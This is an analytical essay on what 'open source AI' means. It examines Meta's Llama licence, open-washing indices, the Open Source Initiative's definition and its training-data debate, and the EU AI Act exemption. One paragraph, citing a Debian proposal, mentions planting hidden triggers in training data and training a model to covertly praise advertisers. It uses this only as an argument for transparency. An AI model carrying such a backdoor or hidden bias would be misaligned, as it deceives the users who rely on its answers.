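The objection about missing components arose with the new definition, which asks for detailed information about the training data. Llama did not meet that requirement either.

Meta's reply fairly answers the objection about data, since nobody had settled what a model's "source" was, but it doesn't answer the objection about the licence. The licence treats a company with 800 million users differently from one with 600 million, and this is as easy to see with a neural network as with any other software.

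Zuckerberg compared Llama with Linux, but the Linux licence has no user threshold. If it had contained Llama's clause, Meta, with more than three billion users, would have needed permission from the owners of Linux to run Linux on its own servers, and they could have refused for any reason. Zuckerberg complained that Apple had put him in roughly that position.

The rival definitions don't support Meta's use of the label either, although Meta is right that they exist. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) lists several. One is a six-step scale from closed to open, which doesn't say where "open source" begins. Another, the Model Openness Framework, has three classes, but it counts a component only if its developer released it under an open licence.

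The licence objection is therefore sound, though its practical importance is easy to exaggerate. Meta's threshold, the best-known of the three restrictions, affects a handful of companies. SiliconANGLE reports that Stability AI, which also called its image models open, required a paid licence from any business with more than a million dollars in annual revenue, a rule that must affect far more people. Llama's other two restrictions matter more to an ordinary programmer, because the acceptable-use policy applies to every user and the European exclusion applies to every developer in 27 countries.

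The objection to the restrictions would also have been easier to meet than the objection to the unpublished training data. Meta could have removed the restrictions by changing a few paragraphs of the license. Publishing the data would have revealed people's conversations and, very probably, given Meta's opponents evidence to use in court.

### Measuring open-washing

Critics call it "open-washing" when a company markets a restricted release as open. The most cited attempt to measure this is *Rethinking open source generative AI* (2024) by Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, language researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands. They examined more than 45 text and image generators that their makers presented as open, and rated each as open, partly open or closed on 14 items, including the training data, weights, code, licence, scientific papers and means of access. OLMo and BLOOMZ,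 a version of BLOOM, ranked near the top for openness, and Llama 2 and Llama 3 near the bottom. Many of the systems were "open weight" at best, and developers were particularly secretive about the data used in training and fine-tuning.

The European Open Source AI Index, which grew out of this work, publishes similar assessments on a website and adds new models as they appear. These updates make it more useful than a single paper, because last year's models are soon forgotten. Buyers can also check whether a particular component is missing instead of relying on the total score.

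Llama did much better on Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which checked ten companies' public documents against 100 criteria in October 2023. Llama 2 came first with 54 points, ahead of BLOOMZ with 53 and OpenAI's closed GPT-4 with 48. The two results don't contradict each other, because Stanford compared Meta with companies that published no weights and gave points for things like a clear usage policy. The acceptable-use policy that breaks the Open Source Definition could therefore raise Llama's score on the index.

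In the Stanford researchers' December 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 from 58 the year before. The researchers described Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba as quite opaque, even though all three release their models' weights.

Any total of this kind depends on what the researchers choose to count. The licence is one of 14 items in the Radboud list, so a developer could forbid all commercial use and lose very little. A published paper earns credit, though the Open Source Initiative would ignore it. The individual marks are more reliable than the ranking because anyone can check, for example, whether a dataset is available, and few people would dispute the answer.

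Paris and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably identify open-washing while they disagree about what openness means. The word also accuses the developer of deception, which the scores alone can't support, because a company that withholds data to deceive customers gets the same low score as one that withholds it for privacy or on its lawyers' advice. The scores do show a gap between the label "open source" and what a developer releases, and for Llama that gap is large.

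### Meta's motive

Whatever Meta intended, its use of "open source" for Llama fits Stevenson's account of a persuasive definition quite well. Among programmers, the phrase had a settled descriptive meaning for licences and carried a lot of approval. Meta applied it to a model that most people could download and use free of charge, subject to conditions. The phrase still carried that approval, and the comparison with Linux reinforced it.

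Most of the public evidence about Meta's intentions concerns its decision to give away Llama's weights. Linåker and colleagues quote Zuckerberg's explanation that the more people use Llama, "the more the flywheel will spin" for improving it. Analyst Andy Thurai made the same point less kindly, telling SiliconANGLE that Meta wanted attention and free testing. These reasons don't explain why Meta called the result "open source", since it could have used "open-weight" and would still have attracted many of the same developers.

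Meta's staff may have called Llama "open source" without much thought and with no intent to mislead. In 2023 many AI researchers used the term loosely for any model they could download, and Meta had published a good deal of real open-source software, including PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building such models.

That explanation gets weaker with time. After July 2023 Meta knew that the Open Source Initiative, which is responsible for the definition, objected, and why. Zuckerberg still used the phrase in the title of his letter a year later, so Meta chose to keep a name it knew was disputed. It may have done so because the name was good for business or because it sincerely thought the Initiative had no right to decide. Its public statements fit either reason, and nobody has produced internal messages that would show which was true.

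### Enforcing the terms

Whether use restrictions work as safeguards depends on what happens when somebody breaks them. Meta can terminate the rights of anyone who breaches the Llama 3.2 licence, and that person must then delete the model. But Meta has to learn of the breach first, and any dispute under the licence must go to the courts of California.

A Californian judgment would not have helped much against the best-known breach, the alleged Chinese military use that Özcan and colleagues mention. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to China's army had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and against its policy, and that one outdated model hardly mattered compared with China's own spending on AI.

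A few days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama for military work. The Chinese researchers had already ignored the ban on military use, and the Americans now had an exception to it, but a defence company in Brazil, for example, was still bound by it. The ban did less to prevent military AI than to let Meta choose which armies could use Llama, at least among those that obey licences.

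There appears to be no public case in which Meta sued someone or cancelled a licence over a forbidden use of Llama. It has, however, acted against unauthorised copying. In March 2023, after the weights of the first Llama leaked, it sent GitHub a copyright notice asking it to remove a tool for downloading them, but copies of the weights stayed in circulation.

Ordinary developers often disregard model licences too, probably without noticing. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), by James Jewitt and colleagues, traced licences across 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5 percent of cases where developers built a model into an application, they dropped restrictive terms by putting a permissive licence on the result. The audit covers many companies' models, so this figure is not specific to Llama. Dropping a term also doesn't mean that anyone used the model in a forbidden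 way, but a ban is unlikely to influence developers who don't know about it.

The restrictions still have some effect, mainly on people who are already cautious. A large company with a legal department will read them and usually comply, and the cloud firms that host Llama have a reputation to protect.

Meta has much more power over customers of its hosted service, because it can close their accounts. ConductAtlas' *Meta — Llama API Terms of Service* (2026), from a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports that in July 2026 Meta dropped the 700-million-user limit and the ban on multimodal access in the EU for that service. Those changes don't apply to the Llama weights. The user limit seems unlikely ever to have been a safety measure, since the largest companies are among those best able to test a model before using it.

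### What Meta releases in 2026

Meta stopped publishing its best models in April 2026, when it introduced Muse Spark as a proprietary product. Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include "new open source models". In August the company announced a return to open weights. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) describes the announcement and a 6,000-word essay in which Zuckerberg set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic.

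| Release | Can people download the weights? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (July 2023) | Yes | Meta's own licence, with a user threshold and banned uses |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Yes | The same, and no rights for developers based in the EU |
| Muse Spark (April 2026) | No | Proprietary |
| Muse Glimmer (August 2026) | Yes | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |
| Muse Spark Open (October 2026) | Yes | Meta's own licence, free for "many developers" |
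| Muse Wonder (autumn 2026) | No | Proprietary |

Muse Glimmer is a small model with 30 billion parameters. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF* (2026) lists its licence as Apache 2.0, which has no user threshold and no list of forbidden purposes, so Meta's competitors can use the model without asking. Thurai predicted in 2024 that Meta would never release a fully open-source model, because rivals could then use it for free. Meta now lets rivals use Muse Glimmer for free, but the model is far below Meta's best.

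The programmer Simon Willison, in *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (2026), calls the licence "clean" and a step up from the "janky" ones that came with Llama. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls the model "open source" in its title. On this usage, a model counts as open source if its weights have an open licence, regardless of its training data. Such a licence resolves the Open Source Initiative's 2023 objection but not its 2024 one.

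The larger release came on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters that people can run at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert also ranks it as the strongest American open model, and by a wide margin. Meta says it gave the model extra safety training because it was releasing the weights.

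The announcement accurately calls the model "open-weight", as critics had been asking. The licence has "limited commercial terms", and if only "many" developers may use the model for free, others presumably have to pay or ask permission. So Meta kept the kind of restrictions that caused the original dispute but dropped the disputed name in this announcement. Meta still uses the name elsewhere. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, expects "open source AI" to dominate the industry.

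Wang also said that Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, and Muse Wonder remains closed. In 2024 Zuckerberg promoted openness as the safer course, but in July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Kitson notes that Zuckerberg has also recently suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, which is hard to reconcile with how Meta treats its own.

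Some journalists think the AI Act helps explain the new arrangement. Constantin (2026) observes in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the Act's open-source exemption rewards a company for opening a weaker model and closing the stronger one. According to the subheading of Kitson's article, the new model will take advantage of exemptions. Neither article quotes Meta giving this as a reason. The licence also weakens this explanation, because the European Commission does not accept user thresholds or separate commercial licences in a model that claims the exemption. Muse Glimmer, which is under Apache 2.0, would be a much better candidate for the exemption.

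## The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI

Muse Glimmer's licence would satisfy the Open Source Initiative's rules for software. The Initiative's rules for AI are stricter, because a licence only covers what a developer has published. The Initiative released version 1.0 of these rules, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), on 28 October 2024, after more than two years of work. The main dispute has been whether a model's training data is its source code. If it is, a developer that keeps the data private cannot call the model open source, even if it publishes everything else.

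### What the definition requires

The Open Source Initiative based its definition on Stallman's four freedoms, which it rewrote for AI. Anyone may use an open-source AI system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. Llama and BLOOM fail the first requirement because their licences forbid certain uses. The definition makes no exception for dangerous uses, and in its FAQ the Initiative treats safety as a separate matter, partly for governments.

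Studying and modifying a system takes more than permission. The OSAID takes over the 1998 definition's test, the form people would prefer for making changes, and lists what this "preferred form" must include for machine learning:

- Parameters: the weights and any other settings that the system learned.
- Code: everything used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data.
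- Data information: a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

The Initiative requires the code to have a licence it has approved. It requires only approved "terms" for the parameters, because nobody yet knows whether copyright covers weights. The requirements are the same whether a developer calls its release a system, a model or weights, so a company that advertises "open source weights" must still describe its data.

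Data information means a complete description of all the training data, including data that the developer cannot share. It must cover where the data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or that others can get from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to find it. Drafts from earlier in 2024 were looser. Version 0.0.8 gave most of these items only as examples, and version 1.0 made them compulsory.

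The Open Source Initiative's FAQ is slightly stricter than the definition. Under the FAQ, developers must share any data they can lawfully pass on, while the definition requires only the description and the lists. Suppose a company pays people to write a million conversations to train its chatbot and owns all of them. The FAQ would require the company to publish the conversations, but the definition's wording, which a lawyer would go by, would let it describe them without publishing them.

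### How the Initiative wrote it

The Open Source Initiative started discussing open source AI in 2022, with podcasts and panels. According to its record of the process, it proposed in early 2023 to work on a definition until 2025, in a process modelled on the consultation that produced version 3 of the GPL. Its partners all thought this was too slow. They feared that "open source AI" would lose any clear meaning and that European regulators would write their own definition. The board therefore set a deadline of October 2024. It also required that some existing AI systems meet the definition, and that developers, users and people affected by AI support it.

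The consulting firm Do Big Good ran the drafting from late 2023. Participants worked on the four freedoms at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa, and more than 50 volunteers took part in the process. A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation paid for recruiting people beyond the usual American and European programmers. The Initiative itself depends on corporate sponsors, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon.

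In February 2024 volunteers formed four groups to examine Llama 2, BLOOM, the image-processing library OpenCV, and Pythia, a set of language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. Members voted on which components people need in order to use, study, modify and share each system. Their combined votes classed the weights and most of the code as "required", the code for preparing data as "likely required", and the training datasets as only "maybe required".

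The organisers then set the cutoff just above "maybe required". They admit that this was arbitrary and say they wanted to test whether a definition that did not require the dataset would still exclude Llama, Microsoft's Phi and xAI's Grok while including Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States.

Volunteers tried the drafts on 13 systems in the spring and summer of 2024. Most could not finish, because they couldn't find the necessary documents. These are the results that the Initiative published:

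| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| Passed | Pythia (EleutherAI), OLMo (Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (LLM360), T5 (Google) |
| Would probably pass with different legal terms | BLOOM (BigScience), StarCoder2 (BigCode), Falcon (TII) |
| Failed | Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft), Mixtral (Mistral) |

The results are only a rough guide, because reviewers used drafts, not the final text, and some assessed their own employers' work. Three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, and LLM360 certified itself. The Initiative says the results are not certifications and that it will continue to approve legal documents, not individual models. It therefore leaves developers to claim that their new models meet the definition and other people to check those claims.

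Training data remained the most contested subject. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* acknowledges a "heated debate" over the preferred form. The drafters held a two-day workshop on data in Paris in October 2024, less than three weeks before the definition's release. *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (Cassel, 2024) reported that at least 20 organisations, including Mozilla, SUSE and the Eclipse Foundation, had endorsed the definition by December, and that criticism was growing.

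### Is training data source code?

The simplest argument for the strict view is that a neural network's training data is its source code. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) made this argument in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, writing of the data that "it's how the model gets programmed". On this view, training turns data into weights much as a compiler turns source code into machine instructions, so publishing the weights without the data is like publishing a compiled program without its source code. Perens, who wrote the 1998 definition, also considers the data source code, according to FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?*.

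The Initiative replies that the comparison is wrong. People wrote the Linux kernel line by line, and anyone with the source code can rebuild it. A model's behaviour comes from training, which even its developer may be unable to repeat with the same result. People who want to change a model also usually fine-tune the finished weights rather than go back to the data.

Both sides have a point, because source code serves several purposes that can require different materials in a model. Programmers edit source code, read it to find out what the program does, and build the program from it. With a model, people usually edit the weights, but they may need the data to find out why it behaves as it does, and they need both the data and the training code to build it again. The 1998 test mentions only the form people prefer for making changes, which favours the Initiative. But the OSAID also includes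 the freedom to study a system, and weights are very hard to read.

The most careful case for the strict view is *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025), a message to a mailing list of Debian, the volunteer-run operating system whose guidelines became the 1998 definition. The proposal accepts that weights are enough for some changes to a model but doubts that they are enough for all. It argues that source code should also let people inspect how a program was made, which for a model includes how its developer chose to label the data.

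The message gives sabotage as an example. Someone who controls a small part of the training data can plant a hidden trigger that changes the model's answers to certain requests. A company could also train its model to praise its advertisers' products. Other people who had the data could look for the cause, remove it and retrain the model, at least if it was small. If they had only the weights, they would have to work backwards from the model's behaviour, which is much harder.

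Another Debian developer, Jackson (2018), argued earlier that a user who dislikes a network's results cannot sensibly fix them by editing its numbers. This argument underestimates fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour a great deal without the original data. But fine-tuning may only hide a fault, and the user may never learn its cause.

Debian took up the question in April 2025 but did not settle it. Mo Zhou, who had been in the OSAID's Llama 2 group, proposed that models released without their original training data or training program should fail Debian's guidelines. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who supported putting this to a vote. According to a Debian appendix, such models might still meet the OSAID. On 8 May, Zhou dropped the proposal because the community was "underprepared" to vote on it (Zhou, *withdrawing Proposal A*, 2025).

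Debian's rules might require a model's data to be free whether or not anyone calls it source code. Stefano Zacchiroli, another member of the Llama 2 group, wrote during the debate that data without an open licence was "less nasty" than code without one. smcv (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, replied that Debian is unusual in applying its rules to everything it distributes. If a game has a free program but restricted pictures, Debian moves both out of its main collection, while Fedora, a rival system, keeps them in.

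The Free Software Foundation takes a similar position. In slides from 2025, Kooyman states for the Foundation that the parts of a model that are not software have no equivalent of source code. A reply on the Initiative's forum, in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, welcomed this view of source code as common ground. But the slides also say that training data should be free and that users should be able to retrain a model from scratch. The Foundation reaches Schneier's conclusion without his comparison, on the grounds that users need the data to control their own computing. In April 2026 it again listed "complete training inputs" among the things users need, according to the news site Slashdot.

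Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software projects, objects that the OSAID does not let the public reproduce a model (*Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, 2024). He thinks freely licensed, public training data is the ideal, but does not know whether it is the only way to respect users' rights. He expects that question to take at least a decade to answer, and wanted the Initiative to publish "recommendations" in the meantime.

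The Initiative's strongest practical argument is that developers cannot always legally publish their training data. European copyright law lets them train on some protected works but not republish them, and a work that is free to copy in one country may be protected in another. The Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) adds that any large dataset will contain some copyrighted material by accident, and that a model should not lose its open-source status when such material is found. One contributor to *Training data access*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, predicted that a strict rule on training data would leave only toys and research models.

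That prediction now looks too pessimistic. The Initiative's own 2025 report mentions the Common Pile, an open dataset from EleutherAI, and says that the Allen Institute trains its OLMo models entirely on open datasets. These models are useful for research, though well behind the best open-weight models. The difficulty of sharing data is a reason to allow an exception, but it doesn't show that the data is unimportant for understanding the model.

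### A model trained on hospital records

The Initiative's usual example of data that nobody should publish is medical records. Suppose a hospital uses the records of 200,000 patients to train a neural network that predicts who will develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. If the hospital publishes the weights, all the code and a thorough description of the records under suitable terms, the model is open source under the OSAID, even though the hospital withholds the records themselves.

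A second hospital can run the model and fine-tune it on its own patients' records. It can also follow the description to arrange those records in the same way and train a new version from scratch. So the Initiative is right that people can modify the model without the original data. But the second hospital can rebuild the model only because it has patient records of its own, and even a skilled programmer without access to medical records could not do the same.

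It is harder to find out why the model makes mistakes. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one of them learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending these patients straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The researchers noticed because this model consisted of rules that people could read. A neural network could have learned the same pattern without anybody seeing it in the weights.

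An outsider could test the sepsis model for such a mistake by entering the same patient twice, with and without asthma, but would first have to suspect that the model mishandled asthma. The hospital's description would help if it mentioned how doctors treated asthmatic patients, but the hospital might not think to mention this unless it already knew about the problem. The records would let the outsider look for problems that nobody had thought of.

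Pappacoda (2025), in *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, quotes a stronger claim that, without the dataset, nobody could have verified a model's discovery of a previously unknown biological marker of cancer. That goes too far, since other researchers could look for the marker in other patients, which is how medicine normally checks such a result. But without the dataset, they could not tell whether an error in the original records had caused the model's result.

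This doesn't mean the hospital should publish the records. Its patients may have agreed to let researchers use them for training but not to let strangers read them. Even publishing the weights might reveal parts of the records, because models sometimes memorise some of their training data.

The strict critics accept this. The Free Software Foundation would call the hospital's model nonfree, but says that using such a model could be "ethically excusable" if it does a job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software would have to be free, and users would have to be able to retrain the model. Schneier concedes that the Initiative "has a point" about medical data and suggests the name "open weights", although that name leaves out the code and data description that a hospital may also have published.

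Everyone therefore agrees on what the hospital should publish and withhold, and they disagree only about what to call the result. The Initiative's name is fair to people who want to adapt the model, but people who want to study it would expect more from that name than the hospital can give, so the strict view is better in their case.

The hospital is also an unusually sympathetic case, because it withholds records to protect its patients. The Initiative's reasons for allowing unpublished data include copyright and legal uncertainty, which affect almost every language model trained on text from the web. A company that copied novels may be withholding its data to protect itself from legal claims by the authors. The OSAID treats the company and the hospital alike if each describes its data in full.

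The definition requires developers to disclose what their training data is and where it came from, even if they don't publish it. This limits how secret the data can be, though Schneier wrote that the definition allows "secret training data". A company hiding the existence of pirated books from a court could not honestly meet this requirement.

### The charge that industry captured the definition

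Schneier suspected that the Initiative had been "co-opted by industry players" who wanted to keep their data secret and still use the open source label. Kühn thought the Initiative moved too fast and that its insistence on examples gave more weight to people who would profit if their own systems qualified. He also pointed out that Microsoft's GitHub was the "Thought Leader" for the Initiative's early work on AI.

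Companies had an interest in the result and a chance to influence it, but these alone are weak evidence of motive. Some companies sponsor the Initiative, and six of the 32 people in the four voting groups worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft, Intel or Samsung. The definition they helped to write lets developers withhold data, but six people could not have outvoted the other 26.

The outcome is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest companies captured the process. Two Meta employees took part in the Llama 2 group, yet Llama 2 failed and Meta publicly rejected the definition. Stefano Maffulli, then the Initiative's executive director, replied under Schneier's post that companies like Meta were "vehemently opposing" it. Microsoft's Phi-2 also failed, and the only Google model to pass, T5, was about five years old. None of the three companies endorsed the definition at its launch, though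 some companies complained that the process had left them no time to take an official position.

Industry could still have influenced the definition despite Meta's opposition, since companies might have pushed for a much weaker one and got part of what they wanted. But nobody has produced a message or a witness to show that a sponsor asked for the data rule, so the charge remains a suspicion, and a fairly weak one given the results.

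EleutherAI benefited more clearly. Its employees made up half of the Pythia group, its model passed, and the organisers had chosen their hypothesis partly to keep that model within the definition. But EleutherAI is a non-profit that had published Pythia's training data, so its case hardly supports an explanation based on corporate secrecy.

Kühn's complaint about the examples has better support, because the Initiative's record confirms that the organisers chose a data rule with particular models in mind. This was reasonable, since a definition that no existing system meets gives developers little guidance, and testing a definition against clear cases helps to check it. But it means that the fact that Pythia meets the definition and Llama doesn't can't count as independent evidence that the rule is right.

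Critics also called the voting undemocratic and the choice of volunteers biased. One group's ballot, unlike the others, had an option to vote against a component, although the organisers say that removing those votes did not change the result. Kyle Mitchell, the lawyer who had examined the trademark claims, thought the public quarrel over data had already ended any claim to consensus. He also noted that the Initiative had called its text the industry's "first" definition, and observed in *OSI AI* (Mitchell, 2024) that a first definition invites others.

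### Grades in place of a threshold

The main alternative comes from the Linux Foundation, an industry body that hosts many large open-source projects. Its Model Openness Framework, published in 2024, sorts models into three classes, each of which includes the requirements of the one below:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and documents that describe the model and its data.
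- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them and a research paper.

The framework and the OSAID have a common origin, since the volunteers in 2024 voted on a list of components from an early version of the framework. The Initiative's *Checklist to evaluate machine learning systems* uses the same list. But the OSAID turns the list into a single yes-or-no test. Maffulli defended this in 2025 by comparing it with software, where Linux and BSD have very different licences but both count as open source.

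The various tests would treat the sepsis model as follows:

| Test | What it requires for training data | The hospital's model |
|---|---|---|
| Model Openness Framework, Class III | A description | Qualifies |
| OSAID | A detailed description, with lists of any data that others can get | Open source |
| Model Openness Framework, Class I | The datasets | Does not qualify |
| Free Software Foundation's provisional view | Free data | Nonfree, but perhaps excusable to use |
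| Debian's withdrawn proposal | The original data | Fails the guidelines |

Grades suit buyers and researchers, who can choose the class their project needs. They are less useful in a law that either grants an exemption or doesn't, because someone has to decide which class is high enough. The class names can also mislead. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, report that DeepSeek's R1 received a Class III rating in January 2025 although DeepSeek had not disclosed its training data. DeepSeek could then truthfully advertise R1 as an "Open Model", and few customers would know that this is the name of the lowest class.

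Some critics of the OSAID also wanted more than one tier of open source AI. A contributor to *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI*, another thread on the Initiative's forum, proposed requiring datasets that people can read, even if they don't have full rights to reuse them. Models with completely free data would form a higher tier. This would allow models trained on much of the text on the web to qualify, but not those trained on private hospital records.

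In 2025 the Linux Foundation also published OpenMDW, a short permissive licence for models. Developers had often put a software licence on the weights, though such licences barely cover data or database rights. OpenMDW covers the weights and everything released with them, including code, documents and data, under copyright, patent, database and trade-secret law. Anyone may use and share the material for any purpose, as long as they keep the licence and the notices of origin. Unlike Llama's licence, OpenMDW puts no conditions on the model's output. Users lose their rights under the licence if they sue someone over patents in the material, unless they were sued first.

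OpenMDW makes it simpler to grant permission, but it doesn't require developers to publish anything. A developer could release only a model's weights under OpenMDW, and the model would still not meet the OSAID.

### The Initiative's position in 2026

The Initiative still used version 1.0 in late 2026, although it had been considering changes for more than a year. *12 Months After OSAID v.1*, a session at the All Things Open conference in October 2025, was advertised as covering recommendations to the board for an updated definition.

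By the summer of 2026, open-weight models were in the news and many businesses were publicly defending them. On 16 September, the Initiative published *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), by Katie Steen-James. She agrees with the businesses that open weights widen access and preserve competition. But she argues that they give people only some of the four freedoms, and those only partly, because nobody can fully study a model without its code and either its training data or information about that data.

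This tone is friendlier than in 2025, when the Initiative complained that many people misused "open source AI" to mean "open weights only". Its threshold is the same, but it now also praises models that fall below it. Steen-James overstates the difference in writing that open-weight models share no other components, since the Initiative's own 2025 report credits DeepSeek with releasing more and more of R1's training code.

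Her main example also supports the strict critics' case. Researchers added new facts to OLMo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them. They could do this because the Allen Institute had published the full dataset and copies of the model from different stages of training. The OSAID requires neither, so a model could meet the definition even if its developer only described the data, and the same experiment would be impossible.

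The Initiative has since begun a new round of talks on the definition. It invited people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to the first salon, in Raleigh on 21 October, to examine the definition's effects and how to apply it in practice, according to Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salon* (2026). Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a report from November, presents the meeting as the first in a series on the definition's future. The organisation's new executive director, Duane O'Brien, spoke about its work at the All Things Open conference, according to Open Source Initiative's *ATO 2026* (2026). On 1 December the Initiative published an account of another talk at that conference, by Gabriel Toscano, its fellow for open source AI, on the state of open source AI in 2026.

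## The European Union's AI Act: an exemption for open-source models

The Open Source Initiative hurried its definition partly because its partners feared that European regulators would write their own. The regulators had already done so in the AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, almost three months before the OSAID appeared. The Act places lighter duties on developers of models released under a "free and open-source licence". The phrase combines the two names that Stallman's and Raymond's camps had argued over since 1998.

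This phrase isn't in the Act's list of definitions. Its meaning depends on a few words in the articles, on three recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law) and, in practice, on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission enforces the rules for these models and has said it will follow its own reading.

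### How the exemption arose

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 had no exemption for open source. Whether to add one became controversial, according to the law firm Orrick's *The EU AI Act Open Source Exceptions and Considerations* (2024). Supporters said a law without an exemption would stifle innovation and the sharing of knowledge. Opponents pointed to the security risks of distributing models without restriction.

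In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a version of the Act that exempted open-source components but not "foundation models", the usual term at the time for models like Llama. A month later GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and three other organisations published a joint paper asking for lighter rules on open development. In November France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules for these models. Journalists linked the French position to Mistral, a Paris start-up that had just begun publishing its models' weights. In December the negotiators settled on binding rules, with an exemption for all but the most capable open-source models.

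All of these groups had an interest in the result. GitHub and Hugging Face host other people's models, EleutherAI publishes its own, and France had a promising national company, Mistral. But they could have sincerely believed the argument about innovation, so their interests are weak evidence of why they made it. Mistral attracted more suspicion in February 2024, when it kept the weights of its new best model private and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the Parliament complained that the company had misled them. However, a closed model doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption, so this episode is poor evidence about the exemption in particular.

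To justify the exemption, the legislators wrote in recital 102 that open-source releases help research, innovation and economic growth, and that a model is already highly transparent if its developer publishes the weights and information on its architecture and use.

### Which duties fall away

The Act treats AI systems and AI models separately. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built around it, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, do something Article 5 prohibits, or fall under the transparency rules of Article 50. A hobbyist's open-source program for sorting holiday photos is therefore exempt. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, so the Act covers it whatever its licence, and users of an open-source chatbot must still be told that they are talking to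 a machine.

These exceptions cover most of what the Act regulates, so Article 2(12) changes little for the systems people worry about. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* also lists a small exemption in Article 25(4), under which suppliers of open-source components other than general-purpose models do not have to sign written agreements with the makers of high-risk systems.

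Models have their own exemption in Articles 53(2) and 54(6). The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the text as of July 2026, lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. Article 54 adds a fifth for providers based outside the EU.

| Duty | Provider of a qualifying open-source model |
|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation, and give it to the authorities on request | Exempt |
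| Give information to firms that want to build the model into their own products | Exempt |
| Appoint an authorised representative in the EU (providers based elsewhere) | Exempt |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for owners who opt out of AI training | Must comply |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training | Must comply |

According to the European Commission's *Recital 104*, the legislators kept the two duties about training content because an open-source release doesn't necessarily reveal much about the data or how the developer complied with copyright law. The legislators thus concede part of what Schneier and the other strict critics argued about the OSAID.

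The same reasoning could also apply to testing, because weights don't show how a developer tested its model or what the tests found. Yet the exemption covers the documentation that would record this, so a developer can publish its weights under the MIT licence and never have to describe its testing to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Recital 102's transparency argument is therefore a weak reason to waive this duty, although the argument about helping research may still justify the exemption.

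Other firms still get much of the information that the waived duty would have given them, because a developer qualifies for the exemption only if it publishes "information on model usage" for anyone to read. The Commission expects this to cover the model's inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the tools and instructions needed to build it into a product.

### Where the licence matters

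The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission can designate models trained with less compute too. The provider must then meet every duty in the table and must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that these duties cover open-source models, and that providers must notify the Commission while such a model is still in development.

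This limit makes sense, because releasing a dangerous model's weights is no reason to ask its developer for fewer safety tests.

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose only if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The duties in the table usually don't apply to smaller or narrower models, so a model's licence affects these duties mainly between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP.

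### What the licence must allow

The guidelines interpret the words of Article 53(2) as four rights, and a licence that lacks any of them does not qualify:

- Access. Anyone can obtain the model without paying. The developer may check users' identities for safety or security, but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin.
- Use. The developer may not charge for using the model or use its intellectual property rights to restrict its use.
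- Modification. Anyone can alter the model without paying or asking.
- Distribution. Anyone can pass on the model, altered or not, subject to limited conditions such as crediting the developer.

The list looks like Stallman's four freedoms, but with "access" in place of "study". Recital 102 mentions studying, so the legislators knew of it but left it out of the articles. This may help explain why the Act requires so little material, since people need the training code and data mainly to study a model.

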